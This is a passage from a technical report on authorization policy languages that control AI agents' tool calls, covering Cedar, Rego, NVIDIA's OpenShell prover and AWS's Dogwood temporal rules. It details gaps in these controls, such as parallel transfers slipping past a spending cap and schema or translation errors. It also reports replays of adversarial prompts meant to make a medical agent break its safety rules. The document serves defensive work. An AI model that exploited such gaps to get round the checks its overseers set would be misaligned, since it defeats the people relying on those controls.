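Developers can reply that this code can be small, shared and well tested. AWS's *Using Open Source Cedar to Write and Enforce Custom Authorization Policies* gives the example of a to-do list application. A single short Rust function builds each request, passes it to Cedar with the stored entities and acts on the verdict. Every command calls that function first. When the developers add a policy that gives administrators access to all lists, they don't change the application's code.

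Copying the whole staff directory into Cedar would also avoid the loop above. The host code would turn each row of the directory into one parent link, and Cedar's `in` would follow the links. Tests could cover that code almost completely, including how it handles a circular directory. An expressive language would still require some host code, because a program has to load `data.managers` into OPA.

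But even simple host code can contain mistakes that give users the wrong access. In AWS's example, the team `interns` belongs to the team `temp`. A user, Kesha, belongs only to `temp`, so she can't read a list that its owner has shared with `interns`. If the host code mistakenly recorded `temp` as belonging to `interns`, she could read the list, even though every Cedar policy would still be correct.

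The reply fails when the host code answers the policy question itself. Suppose a developer finds it easier to check approvals in the application and hands Cedar only the result:

```
when { context.amount > 500 && context.approval_ok };
```

An analysis tool can prove that every refund over 500 under this rule requires `approval_ok`, but it can't determine whether Chloe, Dana or nobody approved the refund. The company's policy is readable, but the rule that protects its money is outside it, wherever `approval_ok` is set.

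It also fails when each new rule needs new host code. A company that wants limits per day, per customer and per region would have to write, test and release a counter for each, so it could no longer change its policy without changing its application. One way to judge a design is by whether someone could describe each fact without knowing the policy, as they could with "Ana reports to Ben" but not with `approval_ok`.

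Facts prepared in advance can also become outdated. If Ana changed teams after logging in to AgentCore, the management chain in her token would still let her former managers approve her refunds until the token expired.

### How many real policies each language covers

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tried to express existing policies in simple rules. His system chooses between ways to carry out an agent's task. At first, each rule compared one field with one fixed value and had at most one guard condition.

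Chernov began with 49 policies from Gatekeeper, an OPA project that checks configurations before Kubernetes accepts them. The simple rules could express only 3, mainly because 45 of the 49 contain conditions on the items of a collection, such as "every container's image must come from an allowed repository". After he added conditions of this kind, the rules covered 28. The other 21 needed counting, sums or general text patterns.

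Testing also exposed a mistake he had missed by inspection. At first, the prototype agreed with Gatekeeper's published verdicts in 37 of 42 cases. All five errors involved exemptions, because the rules couldn't check whether the same container was both privileged and missing from the exempt list. With conditions on each item, the prototype agreed in all 42 cases.

Chernov then examined the example policies that Cedar's developers publish. Even the extended rules could express only 8 of 35 conditions, or 23%. They could not express another 24 because those conditions compare two entities, such as a document's owner and the person asking to read it. They also would not be able to express the approval rule for r17, which compares the approved amount with the requested one.

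He also compared verdicts on one example, a streaming service, using only the policies he could express. The official Cedar tool supplied the correct answers for 81 requests:

| Cedar's verdict | Requests | Prototype agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 71 | 71 |
| Allow | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 81 | 78 |

The 96% total isn't very informative, as Chernov points out. An engine that refused everything would have agreed on 88%. The three errors were all refusals of requests that Cedar allows, and he describes such errors as safe. They were refusals because the rules he had to leave out were time-dependent permissions. If he had left out a prohibition, the prototype could have allowed something that Cedar forbids.

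This is fairly strong evidence against flat rules, but it doesn't settle the choice between Cedar and Rego. Cedar's developers wrote the Cedar examples to demonstrate the language, so all of them can be written in it. Cedar would struggle with some of the Gatekeeper policies. The grammar that Cutler and colleagues published has no operator that applies a condition to every container in a list, and 19 of the 49 policies count items or add numbers. Both collections also predate the question of what agents may do, so neither shows how often an agent's policy needs these features.

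Flat rules can also make a policy too long to understand. Hashimoto and colleagues noted in 2010 that even a simplified default policy for SELinux had nearly 40,000 lines. Each line was easy to read, but it was hard to judge what all the lines together permitted. Their Datalog-based language shortens such policies by letting one category of program inherit the permissions of another.

### Why AWS and NVIDIA chose Cedar

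AWS says it uses Cedar in AgentCore because natural language is too ambiguous for security rules and Python is too hard to analyse, since Python programs can have side effects and may never finish. It says Cedar policies finish quickly, auditors without technical training can read them, and AWS's software can check them for contradictions before they take effect.

Cedar's simplicity also allows AgentCore to hide tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway works out which ones the policy would deny regardless of the arguments and leaves them out. A model is unlikely to try to call `delete_account` if it has never seen a tool with that name.

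AWS has an interest in this choice because it created Cedar and sells other services that use it. It also compares Cedar only with natural language and Python, not with Rego, the most obvious alternative.

NVIDIA's decision is more informative because NVIDIA didn't create Cedar. The company developed OpenShell, an open-source system that runs agents in a closed environment and checks their actions from outside. In May 2026, OpenShell's policies were still structured text files. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*, the files listed the directories an agent could read or write and the network addresses each program could reach. The network rules could change while the agent was running.

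Each time an agent's policy changes, somebody has to determine what the new policy permits that the old one didn't. This happens, for example, when an agent that has been working for two days asks for access to another server. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes NVIDIA's work on answering this question with mathematical logic. It appeared two months before the company announced the move to Cedar.

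*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for NVIDIA's move from flat rules to Cedar: software can always compare two Cedar policies, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a route to rules about earlier events. NVIDIA therefore chose a language that is more expressive than flat rules but that it could still analyse.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest too. It sells hardware for running agents, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell* advertises formal policy verification as a product feature. The day after Raman's article, Barkley's *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced that NVIDIA was giving OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) had reported in January that Cedar had joined the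 same foundation. Companies are more likely to adopt OpenShell and Cedar if no single supplier controls them.

However, the argument from open standards doesn't favour Cedar over Rego. The same foundation also hosts OPA and gave it "graduated" status, its highest, in 2021. Cedar and OpenShell are in the sandbox, which AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* describes as a home for early-stage projects.

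### The case for Rego

Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* argues that one flexible language can cover applications, infrastructure and networks, and that Cedar is too limited for some of these uses. Styra created OPA and has offered a commercial version of it, so it also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

The argument for an expressive language is strongest when an agent's request contains a large nested document. Adeniyi (2026), in *How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA*, uses Rego to check descriptions of servers and networks that AI models have written. A description might define forty containers, and the policy has to check each one. In Cedar, the host code would have to do most of that checking. If a company already uses OPA for its servers, its staff also know Rego and have ways to test and distribute policies. Egan,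 in *OPA vs Cedar (Cedar Agent and OPAL)*, points out that both languages need such tools.

Rego's users can also add what they need themselves, whereas a Cedar user who needs a new operator has to wait for the language to change. The `is` operator, which tests an entity's type, took six months from proposal to release in 2023, according to Cedar's records. The delay protects the language's guarantees by giving the designers time to reject additions that would make policies impossible to compare.

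Speed is a weaker reason to choose between them. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, found it 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. An agent gains little from this if both engines answer in milliseconds, since the model often takes seconds to propose a tool call. Other comparisons come from interested parties too. According to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits in 2024 to compare policy languages, and Teleport's follow-up includes a Teleport product.

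Fuchs, who also has a rival design to promote, accepts that Rego is more expressive than Cedar but sees a drawback. A complicated Rego policy is a program, and the people who write it rely mainly on testing to find mistakes. In the Rego version of the refund rule, deleting the line `approval.manager != input.user` would let Ana approve her own refunds, and the policy would still compile. Deleting the corresponding line in Cedar would have the same effect, but a company can use software to compare the old and new Cedar policies and report that the new one permits more.

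## Analysing a policy before it takes effect

Suppose an employee deletes the line that stops Ana from approving her own refunds. A test reveals the mistake only if somebody thinks to try a refund whose requester and approver are the same person. Analysis software can find it without such a test by turning the old and new policies into logical formulas and searching all possible requests for one that the new policy permits and the old one refuses.

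### Turning a policy into a formula

A policy without loops is a fixed set of simple conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", so most of the translation is direct. Besides the check on the action, the Cedar refund rule contains six conditions:

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| S | The amount is at most 500 |
| H | The request includes an approval |
| F | The approval is for this refund |
| B | The approved amount equals the requested amount |
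| D | The approver and the requester are different people |
| U | The requester is `in` the approver, meaning at or below the approver in the hierarchy |

The old policy permits small refunds, and larger ones that meet the other five conditions. The new policy no longer requires D:

```
old   = S or (not S and H and F and B and D and U)
new   = S or (not S and H and F and B and U)
query = new and not old
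```

A request makes `query` true exactly when the new policy permits it and the old one doesn't.

A loop would make this translation much harder. The Python version of the refund rule goes up the management chain one person at a time, so its formula would need a copy of the loop's body for every level. A chain can have any number of levels. For a general-purpose language, Rice's theorem rules out any method that always answers such questions correctly.

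Cedar's `in` operator also handles chains of any length. Instead of following the chain, the formula treats U as an unknown that may be true or false and adds the laws that every hierarchy obeys: everyone is `in` themselves; if Ana is below Ben and Ben is below Chloe, then Ana is below Chloe; and two different people can't each be below the other. Because a Cedar policy can refer to only a limited number of entities, the software has to write out these laws only for the entities that the two policies mention.

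### Searching for a counterexample

An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that no such values exist. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is a set of laws for one kind of value, such as whole numbers or strings.

The solver has two parts. The first ignores what the conditions mean and searches for a combination of true and false conditions that makes the whole formula true. The second checks whether any actual values could produce that combination. If none could, the solver rules out the combination and searches for another.

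For the refund query, the first part can reason as follows:

1. S must be false, because the old policy permits every small refund.
2. H, F, B and U must be true, because otherwise the new policy would refuse the request.
3. D must be false, because otherwise the old policy would permit the request too.

Only one combination remains, and the second part looks for values that fit it. An amount of 501 makes S false. If D is false, the approver is the requester, and U is then true because everyone is `in` themselves. The solver returns a *counterexample*, a concrete request on which the two policies differ. With familiar names in place of the solver's invented ones, it looks like this:

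| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Requester | Ana |
| Refund | r17 |
| Amount | 501 |
| Refund named in the approval | r17 |
| Amount named in the approval | 501 |
| Approver | Ana |

An employee who has never seen the formula can tell from this table what went wrong.

The company can also check the opposite formula, `old and not new`. Every condition in the new policy is also in the old one, so no combination of values satisfies the formula, and the solver reports that it is *unsatisfiable*. This proves that the new policy still permits every refund that the old one permitted, whatever the amount and however long the management chain.

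In the worst case, the search takes exponential time. A hundred independent conditions have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, but solvers usually avoid checking most of them because one contradiction can rule out many at once.

The search also covers facts that may never occur. If the approval system already prevents people from approving their own refunds, the request in the table will never reach the engine. If the company added that as an assumption, the solver would find no difference between the policies, but this conclusion would hold only as long as the approval system worked as assumed.

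### The standard checks

Four common checks each use the solver to search for a particular kind of request. If none exists, the company learns something about its policy.

| Check | The solver looks for a request that | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that never applies | Meets the rule's conditions | The rule has no effect |
| A rule that always applies | Involves the rule's action but fails its conditions | The rule covers every use of the action |
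| A permission that a prohibition cancels | Meets the permission's conditions and no prohibition's | The permission has no effect |
| A change that widens access | The new policy permits and the old one refuses | The change adds no access |

AWS gives an example of each. In the first, a rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is "Gold" and the customer's tier is "Platinum". The rule's author meant "or". The solver's first part can treat both conditions as true, but the second part rejects this because one string can't equal two different strings.

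Another rule permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items, or has fewer than 100, or comes from a Platinum customer. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the rule permits every bulk discount, regardless of the customer's tier.

The third example has two rules that are each reasonable alone. One permits refunds under 100 for Gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under 500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since a prohibition overrides a permission, the first rule never lets a refund through. Complete cancellation like this suggests a mistake, but partial overlap is normal because companies write prohibitions to limit permissions. The 90-day rule, for example, blocks some of the refunds that other rules permit.

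The last example concerns a rule that permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An employee adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order includes such a product *and* has more than 200 items. The policy is longer and looks stricter. With L for "includes a limited-edition product" and Q for the quantity, the two versions are:

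```
old = Q >= 50 and not L
new = Q >= 50 and not (L and Q > 200)
```

An exception with more conditions covers fewer orders, so the permission covers more. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, although the old policy refused it. `new and not old` simplifies to "L and Q is between 50 and 200", so every limited-edition order in that range now gets the discount. AWS's tool reports that the new policy treats refunds exactly as before and is more permissive for bulk discounts.

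AWS runs such checks when somebody drafts a policy and again when the company attaches policies to the AgentCore gateway. The second time, the software examines all the policies together, and if it finds an error, it rejects the change with an explanation.

Like Cedar, Common Expression Language has a verifier, introduced in Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026). In one example, a rule allows port 80 in production or port 443 in production, and a coding agent shortens it by writing the production check only once. Without brackets, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the shorter rule would also allow port 443 outside production. Checking whether the two rules are equivalent exposes the mistake.

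These checks need no information about what the company wants, so they miss many mistakes. For example, they miss the error in the version of the 90-day rule that satisfies Cedar's validator but lets through refunds whose order age is missing. This rule applies to some refunds and not to others, and it cancels no permission completely, so it passes the first three checks. To find the gap, the company has to write down its requirement that every permitted refund has a known order age of at most 90 days, and ask the solver for a request that breaks it. The solver returns a small refund with no order age. With the corrected rule, it finds no such request.

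### What Cedar's developers proved in Lean

If the translation into a formula were wrong, the solver could correctly solve the wrong problem. Cedar's developers guarded against this with Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved several properties of it:

- **Evaluation.** The evaluator finishes on every policy and request.
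- **Verdicts.** The engine denies by default and gives prohibitions precedence, whatever the order of the rules.
- **Validation.** If a policy passes the validator, it can't cause a type error, such as comparing the size of a name and a number, on any request that fits the schema. Other errors remain possible, for example when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers.
- **Translation.** The formula matches the evaluator's behaviour. If no counterexample to the formula exists, no request breaks the property, and every counterexample corresponds to a request that does.

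The proof about translation depends on restrictions in the Cedar language. Policies must first pass the validator, which determines whether each value is a number, a string or an entity. The formula must also be finite, so the proof relies on Cedar having no loops, recursion or conditions on each item of a list, and on its limit on the entities a policy can reach. If a Cedar rule could search for "some approval", the formula would have to cover an unlimited number of approvals, and the solver might never finish.

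The proofs apply to the Lean model, but companies run a version of Cedar written in Rust. Every night, the developers run about 100 million random tests that compare the Rust program with the model, according to a summary of a talk by Varun Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at AWS (AI Engineer, 2026). These tests could still miss a rare difference. The solver is also a separate program, so a bug in it could produce a wrong answer even if the formula is correct.

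### Reviewing changes while an agent works

Comparing policies is most useful when they change often. For example, NVIDIA's OpenShell lets an agent ask for more access during a task. NVIDIA says its *policy prover* either proves that a policy's permissions stay within a boundary or finds a concrete action that exceeds it. The prover relies on Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

In OpenShell's approval loop, the environment first blocks an action. The agent reads a file of instructions and proposes a narrow new rule, and the gateway runs the prover on the proposal. The prover answers four fixed questions about what the change would add. If it finds nothing to report, the gateway approves the rule automatically. Otherwise the proposal waits for review, and the agent uses no model tokens while it waits. After approval, the environment loads the new policy and the agent tries again.

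For example, an agent might explain that it needs to upload information about a software release. OpenShell's prover reports that the proposed rule would allow the program `curl` to send PUT requests, which can replace data, to GitHub's servers. The reviewer can compare this with the task without trusting the agent's explanation or reading the policy file. The prover reports what kind of access a change adds but doesn't rate how serious it is. Any risk score comes later and has to build on the prover's findings.

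The proposal format limits what an agent can ask for. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a proposal can cover network addresses and the methods and paths of web requests, but it can't automatically open access to private network addresses.

A reviewer who sees only one change at a time could approve ten small additions that together give an agent too much access. *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026), a June draft by an OpenShell contributor, addresses this by comparing each proposed policy with a fixed maximum that security staff have approved. A proposal fails if it permits anything outside that maximum, regardless of how many changes came before it. The draft also measures how much a proposal adds to the current policy, so that narrow requests could be handled differently from broad ones. Its check didn't yet model rules that deny requests,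 so it did not approve comparisons that involved them.

AWS Greenlight, a service available as a preview in December 2026, drafts rules as well as checking them. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a company selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from them. Software then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved policy runs outside the agent, in the AgentCore gateway or in an open-source sandbox called Strands Box.

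Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this one of Greenlight's main additions to AWS's earlier product. He also points to a solver that examines different orders of tool calls and to rules that depend on earlier events in a task. These rules are harder to analyse than rules about a single request.

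Dickson praises AWS for publishing the assumptions behind Greenlight's proofs. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proofs don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The access check applies only to the gateway the company names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another. Some checks are inconclusive.

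### When a model writes the policy

Few people who know a company's refund policy can write Cedar, so several systems have a language model translate plain-language instructions into rules. In AgentCore, an administrator describes which tools an agent may use and under what conditions. The model writes Cedar policies, and the validator checks that they refer to real tools and arguments. AWS's analysis software then looks for rules that permit everything, forbid everything or contain conditions that can never be met. The model receives any errors and corrects the policy.

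This catches the mistake with the Gold and Platinum tiers. It doesn't catch a clear and consistent rule that means the wrong thing. Suppose the administrator writes "a manager must approve refunds over 500", and the model translates this as follows:

```
when { context.amount > 500 && context.approval.role == "manager" };
```

The company meant a manager above Ana, but this rule accepts a manager from any department. Checking for rules whose conditions never hold, rules whose conditions always hold, and rules that another rule cancels would not reveal this mistake. If this is the first version of the policy, there is also no older version to compare it with.

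Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a second language model to look for such errors. Their system derives a Cedar schema from the descriptions of an agent's tools, and Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the policies. Cedar's software checks the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and can return them up to three times. The second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the policies match the original text.

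Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule safety policy for these tasks and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The new system covered more of the 88 rules automatically. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy further restrictions from Hong's code into Cedar, so not every blocked action in their results was due to the translated text.

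They then replayed recorded runs through the policy. Some runs came from ordinary tasks and others from adversarial prompts that tried to make the agent break the rules. The policy can't block an agent that only talks, but it can block one that only reads. It stopped 198 of the 691 runs in which the agent didn't try to change a record. It was much stricter when the agent did try. Added together across three versions of the agent's tools, the results for those runs were:

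| Tasks | Runs with an attempted change | Runs that the policy blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 (98%) |
| Adversarial | 99 | 99 (100%) |

The policy stopped every attack that involved a change, but it also stopped almost all the ordinary work that involved one. A policy that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. Many of the blocks may have been correct, since agents in the ordinary runs often broke the 88 rules. Even so, a hospital couldn't use an agent that almost never manages to update a record. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules enforced, but not how much useful work remained possible. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

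The two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. Both depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, which a Cedar rule can use only if other software records it and supplies it as a fact.

### Checking a policy against a separate statement of intent

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach to errors of meaning. Its system first builds a precise statement of what the policy should permit, which a reviewer approves in small pieces. After approval, a model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the statement.

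The statement consists of *floors*, which describe requests the policy must permit, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may permit. In the researchers' example, a musician shares an album with her band. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. One floor covers band members' downloads of tracks that aren't under embargo. The ceiling excludes all downloads of embargoed tracks and any downloads by outsiders.

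When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar sends the model a counterexample like this with an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy refuses something in a floor, AutoCedar instructs the model to loosen it. The model can't change the floors and ceilings.

In one experiment, the researchers supplied correct floors and ceilings for 221 tasks. Both models tested, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, eventually met all the requirements in every task. They needed fewer than three attempts on average and cost less than five cents per task. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84 when given the requirements but only one attempt, on 94 when it could retry with the solver's ordinary messages, and on all 100 when it received AutoCedar's instructions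 instead of those messages.

Two harder experiments began with plain language and compared AutoCedar with the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writing policies directly:

| Measure | AutoCedar | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the correct one, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests that the generated schema could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests that the policy decided correctly, out of 316 | 268 | 109 |

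The 200 cases are probably easier than a company's own documents, because a model wrote their instructions from precise specifications. The 316 requests came from existing requirements for a medical system, a course registration system and a conference system. Direct writing did worst on the medical system, where its broad actions and generic resources obscured distinctions the rules depended on.

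AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed the solver's checks against their own floors and ceilings. Nineteen were still wrong because the floors or ceilings misstated the instructions. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to permit requests it should have refused, an error that could make a refund agent pay refunds it shouldn't.

The solver adds less here than the design might suggest. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors AutoCedar calculates would produce a policy that passes all its checks. Little can go wrong in assembling the individual statements once a reviewer has approved them, so most of the risk lies in the approval. A language model can act as the reviewer, and the researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

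A reviewer also has to examine the schema, because it determines which distinctions the rules can make. If the schema gives each user a role such as "band member", a rule based on that role lets members of any band download the album. A schema that links each album to its band, and each band to its members, avoids this. No later check can detect the mistake in the first schema, as with the manager from another department, because every floor and ceiling uses that schema's vocabulary.

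Another gap is that AutoCedar creates no floors or ceilings for actions the instructions never mention. If the model added a rule letting fans delete tracks, for example, no check would reject it. A company could close this gap by giving each unmentioned action a ceiling that permits nothing.

Some instructions are too vague to translate at all. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst CBINEWS quotes, says that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but that a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

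Concrete examples can help reviewers find errors of meaning, since it is easier to judge whether Ana should receive a particular refund than whether a formula is right. Greenlight provides such examples by previewing a new rule on recorded calls. If the preview shows that the rule would have blocked a refund that Chloe properly approved last week, staff will probably notice. But an agent's log contains mostly legitimate work and few attempts at fraud, so such a preview is better at revealing rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax.

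## Writing rules about an agent's earlier actions

A policy that reads only the current request can't stop Ana's agent from splitting a refund of 800 into two of 400, or limit the number of refunds. Suppose the company allows three refunds an hour on each account. The third and fourth requests can be identical in every field, but the engine has to permit only the third. Cedar always returns the same verdict for the same request and facts, so it can't enforce the limit unless other software supplies a count.

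| Rule | What the engine has to know |
|---|---|
| A refund over 500 needs an approval from the last 30 minutes | Whether a matching approval came first |
| The agent may attempt three refunds an hour on one account | How many attempts it has made |
| Small refunds on one order may not exceed 500 together | Their running total |
| Money may go only to an account that the agent has looked up | What an earlier tool call returned |

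Host code could keep these counts and totals and pass them to Cedar, but each new limit would then need new code. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier tool calls. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, a forbidding rule still overrides a permitting one, and the engine still denies requests by default.

### The "when temporal" clause

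A Cedar condition follows the word `when` or `unless`. In Dogwood, a condition about the past follows `when temporal` or `unless temporal`. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a refund rule for a bank's service agent that needs little change to fit Ana's company:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
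unless temporal {
    formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
        input.refund: context.input.refund,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

`request_approval` is a tool that asks a manager to approve a refund. `input.refund` is a field of the earlier event, and `context.input.refund` is a field of the current request. The rule blocks r17 at 800 unless the tool returned an approval for r17 at 800 within the last 30 minutes. AWS's version compares only the charge number, so an agent could get approval for one amount and then refund another. Both versions rely on the approval tool to check that the approver has the right position.

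The word `response` matters because Dogwood distinguishes three kinds of event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines them for AgentCore:

| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | The engine authorizes a call | The tool's inputs |
| `response` | The tool finishes successfully | The inputs and outputs |
| `error` | The policy denies the call or the tool fails | The inputs |

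If the rule named a `request` event, asking for approval would be enough, whatever the manager answered. Whichever event the rule names, the company also has to permit `request_approval`. Otherwise the engine denies every attempt to get an approval, and no large refund can qualify.

This rule lets one approval cover any number of refunds of r17 for half an hour. To make the approval good for one use, the company can replace the temporal condition with a `since` condition:

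```
!Action::"issue_refund"::response{
    input.refund: context.input.refund
}
since within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
    input.refund: context.input.refund,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
}
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if a matching approval arrived in the last 30 minutes and no refund of r17 has finished since. These examples shorten AgentCore's notation, which uses longer action names and requires every event pattern to name the gateway.

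### The logic behind the operators

Dogwood builds on a subset of *metric first-order temporal logic*. The logic is temporal because its operators refer to other moments, metric because they can limit how far away those moments are, and first-order because formulas can contain variables that stand for data, such as an amount or an account.

Formulas apply to a log of numbered moments, each with a timestamp. Write τ<sub>i</sub> for the time of moment *i*. The two basic operators then have exact definitions:

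- "`formerly within` *w*, E" holds at moment *i* if E holds at some moment *j* ≤ *i* with τ<sub>i</sub> − τ<sub>j</sub> ≤ *w*.
- "A `since within` *w*, B" holds at moment *i* if B holds at such a moment *j*, and A holds at every moment after *j* up to and including *i*.

Both definitions include the present moment, which can cause mistakes in policies. Suppose the company wants a minute's pause between refunds, and its rule forbids a refund if there was a refund `request` in the last minute. The current request matches this condition, so the rule forbids every refund. AWS's version checks for a `response` instead, because the current refund doesn't have one yet.

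InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists four ready-made operators. They test whether something happened in a window, count how often it happened, count how many different values occurred, and add up a field. All four are shorthand for longer formulas in the underlying logic. Written out in full, a rule against splitting refunds looks like this, assuming that each refund names its order:

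```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 }
when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long). (
        (sum paid for (paid: Long), (m: Timepoint). where (
            formerly within 24h (
                Action::"issue_refund"::request{
                    input.order: context.input.order,
                    input.amount: paid
                } && tp(m)
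            )
        )) == spent && spent > 500
    )
};
```

For each refund the agent requested on this order, the formula collects a pair containing the amount and the moment `m` of the request. Without `m`, two refunds of 400 would be counted once, because a set contains each amount only once. The engine allows the first refund, which brings the total to 400, and refuses the second, which brings it to 800. The condition on the amount leaves larger refunds to the approval rule.

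Checking such a formula against a log always ends if each variable takes its values from recorded events or from a sum over them. Monitors for this logic usually accept only formulas of that kind. Without this restriction, a condition such as "some account that the agent has never looked up" could give the engine an endless list of accounts to check.

### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, so a second call can arrive before the first has finished. AWS illustrates the danger with an agent that may transfer at most 5,000 dollars. It requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any of them settles. InfoQ describes what happens under two policies that differ in one word:

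| Transfer | Total of finished transfers (`response`) | Verdict | Total of requested transfers (`request`) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Allow | 2,000 | Allow |
| Second | 0 | Allow | 4,000 | Allow |
| Third | 0 | Allow | 6,000 | Deny |

The policy that adds up responses lets 6,000 dollars leave the account. Adding the current amount to its total wouldn't help, because each transfer would still appear to be the only one. With that change, the policy would stop the third transfer if each finished before the next began, so a sequential test would not reveal the fault.

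Adding up requests has a drawback too. If the bank rejects the first transfer, its 2,000 dollars still count towards the cap, and the agent may be unable to make a legitimate transfer later. For a cap, this is usually the safer error. AWS advises policy authors to count attempts when they write limits and to check outcomes when they write prerequisites.

AWS's pages differ on whether a refused attempt counts toward a running total. Its guide to writing temporal policies says the engine records a `request` event for each authorized request. Its article on translating policies from natural language treats these events as all attempts, including denied ones. Under the second reading, one refused transfer of 50,000 dollars would use up the cap and block every later transfer until the refused attempt left the time window. A company should test which reading applies before relying on a running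 total.

The single-use approval has the same weakness as the faulty cap. If the agent requests r17 twice in quick succession, the engine may check the second request before the first refund has produced a response, so one approval can cover both. The rule can't simply use requests instead of responses, because the current request would then block itself. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the engine handles only one authorization request per session at a time, but it doesn't wait for the tool to finish. AWS tells developers to let each action finish before starting one that depends on it. A company that can't rely on its agent to wait should have the payment system refuse to pay r17 twice.

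### How Cedar reads a temporal condition

Cedar still makes the final decision. Before it does, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the log and stores the result in a field of the request's context. In effect, Cedar receives a rule like this, in which the field's name is only an illustration:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
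unless { context.approved_in_last_30m };
```

The field resembles the `approval_ok` flag, but its definition is in the policy, where an auditor can read it, whereas the company's real rule behind `approval_ok` was hidden in its application code.

The interpreter needs a log, and InfoQ reports that evaluation time can depend on the log's length. How much the engine has to store depends on the rule. To check for a recent approval, it could keep just the latest matching approval for each refund and amount. To compute a running total over 24 hours, it has to keep each amount until that amount falls outside the 24-hour window.

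The log also has to be trustworthy. According to Dogwood's documentation, operators should use reliable timestamps, authenticate events, keep field and action names consistent, and store the history durably, with each customer's history kept separate. A forged approval in the log has the same effect as one in a database. Tool-call histories can contain personal data, so the company has to decide how long to keep them.

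AWS intended the interpreter it released in August for exploring and testing the language, not for production. It has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine for "temporal governance for agent actions", as well as the open-source sandbox Strands Box, which also uses Dogwood. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that the sandbox checks what an agent has already done before it lets the agent run commands, execute code or call outside services. Rules about history can therefore cover actions that never pass through AgentCore's gateway.

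### Why the automated analysis stops working

The larger drawback is that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions. AWS gives this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

Suppose an employee extends the time limit for approvals from 30 minutes to two hours. After the translation, a solver given only the two context fields would treat them as unrelated. It would correctly report that the new policy might permit a refund that the old one refused. It would also report that the old policy might permit a refund that the new one refuses, which is impossible because an approval from the last 30 minutes is also an approval from the last two hours. To avoid this false alarm, the solver needs laws about time and events, much as it needs laws about hierarchies to analyse Cedar's `in`.

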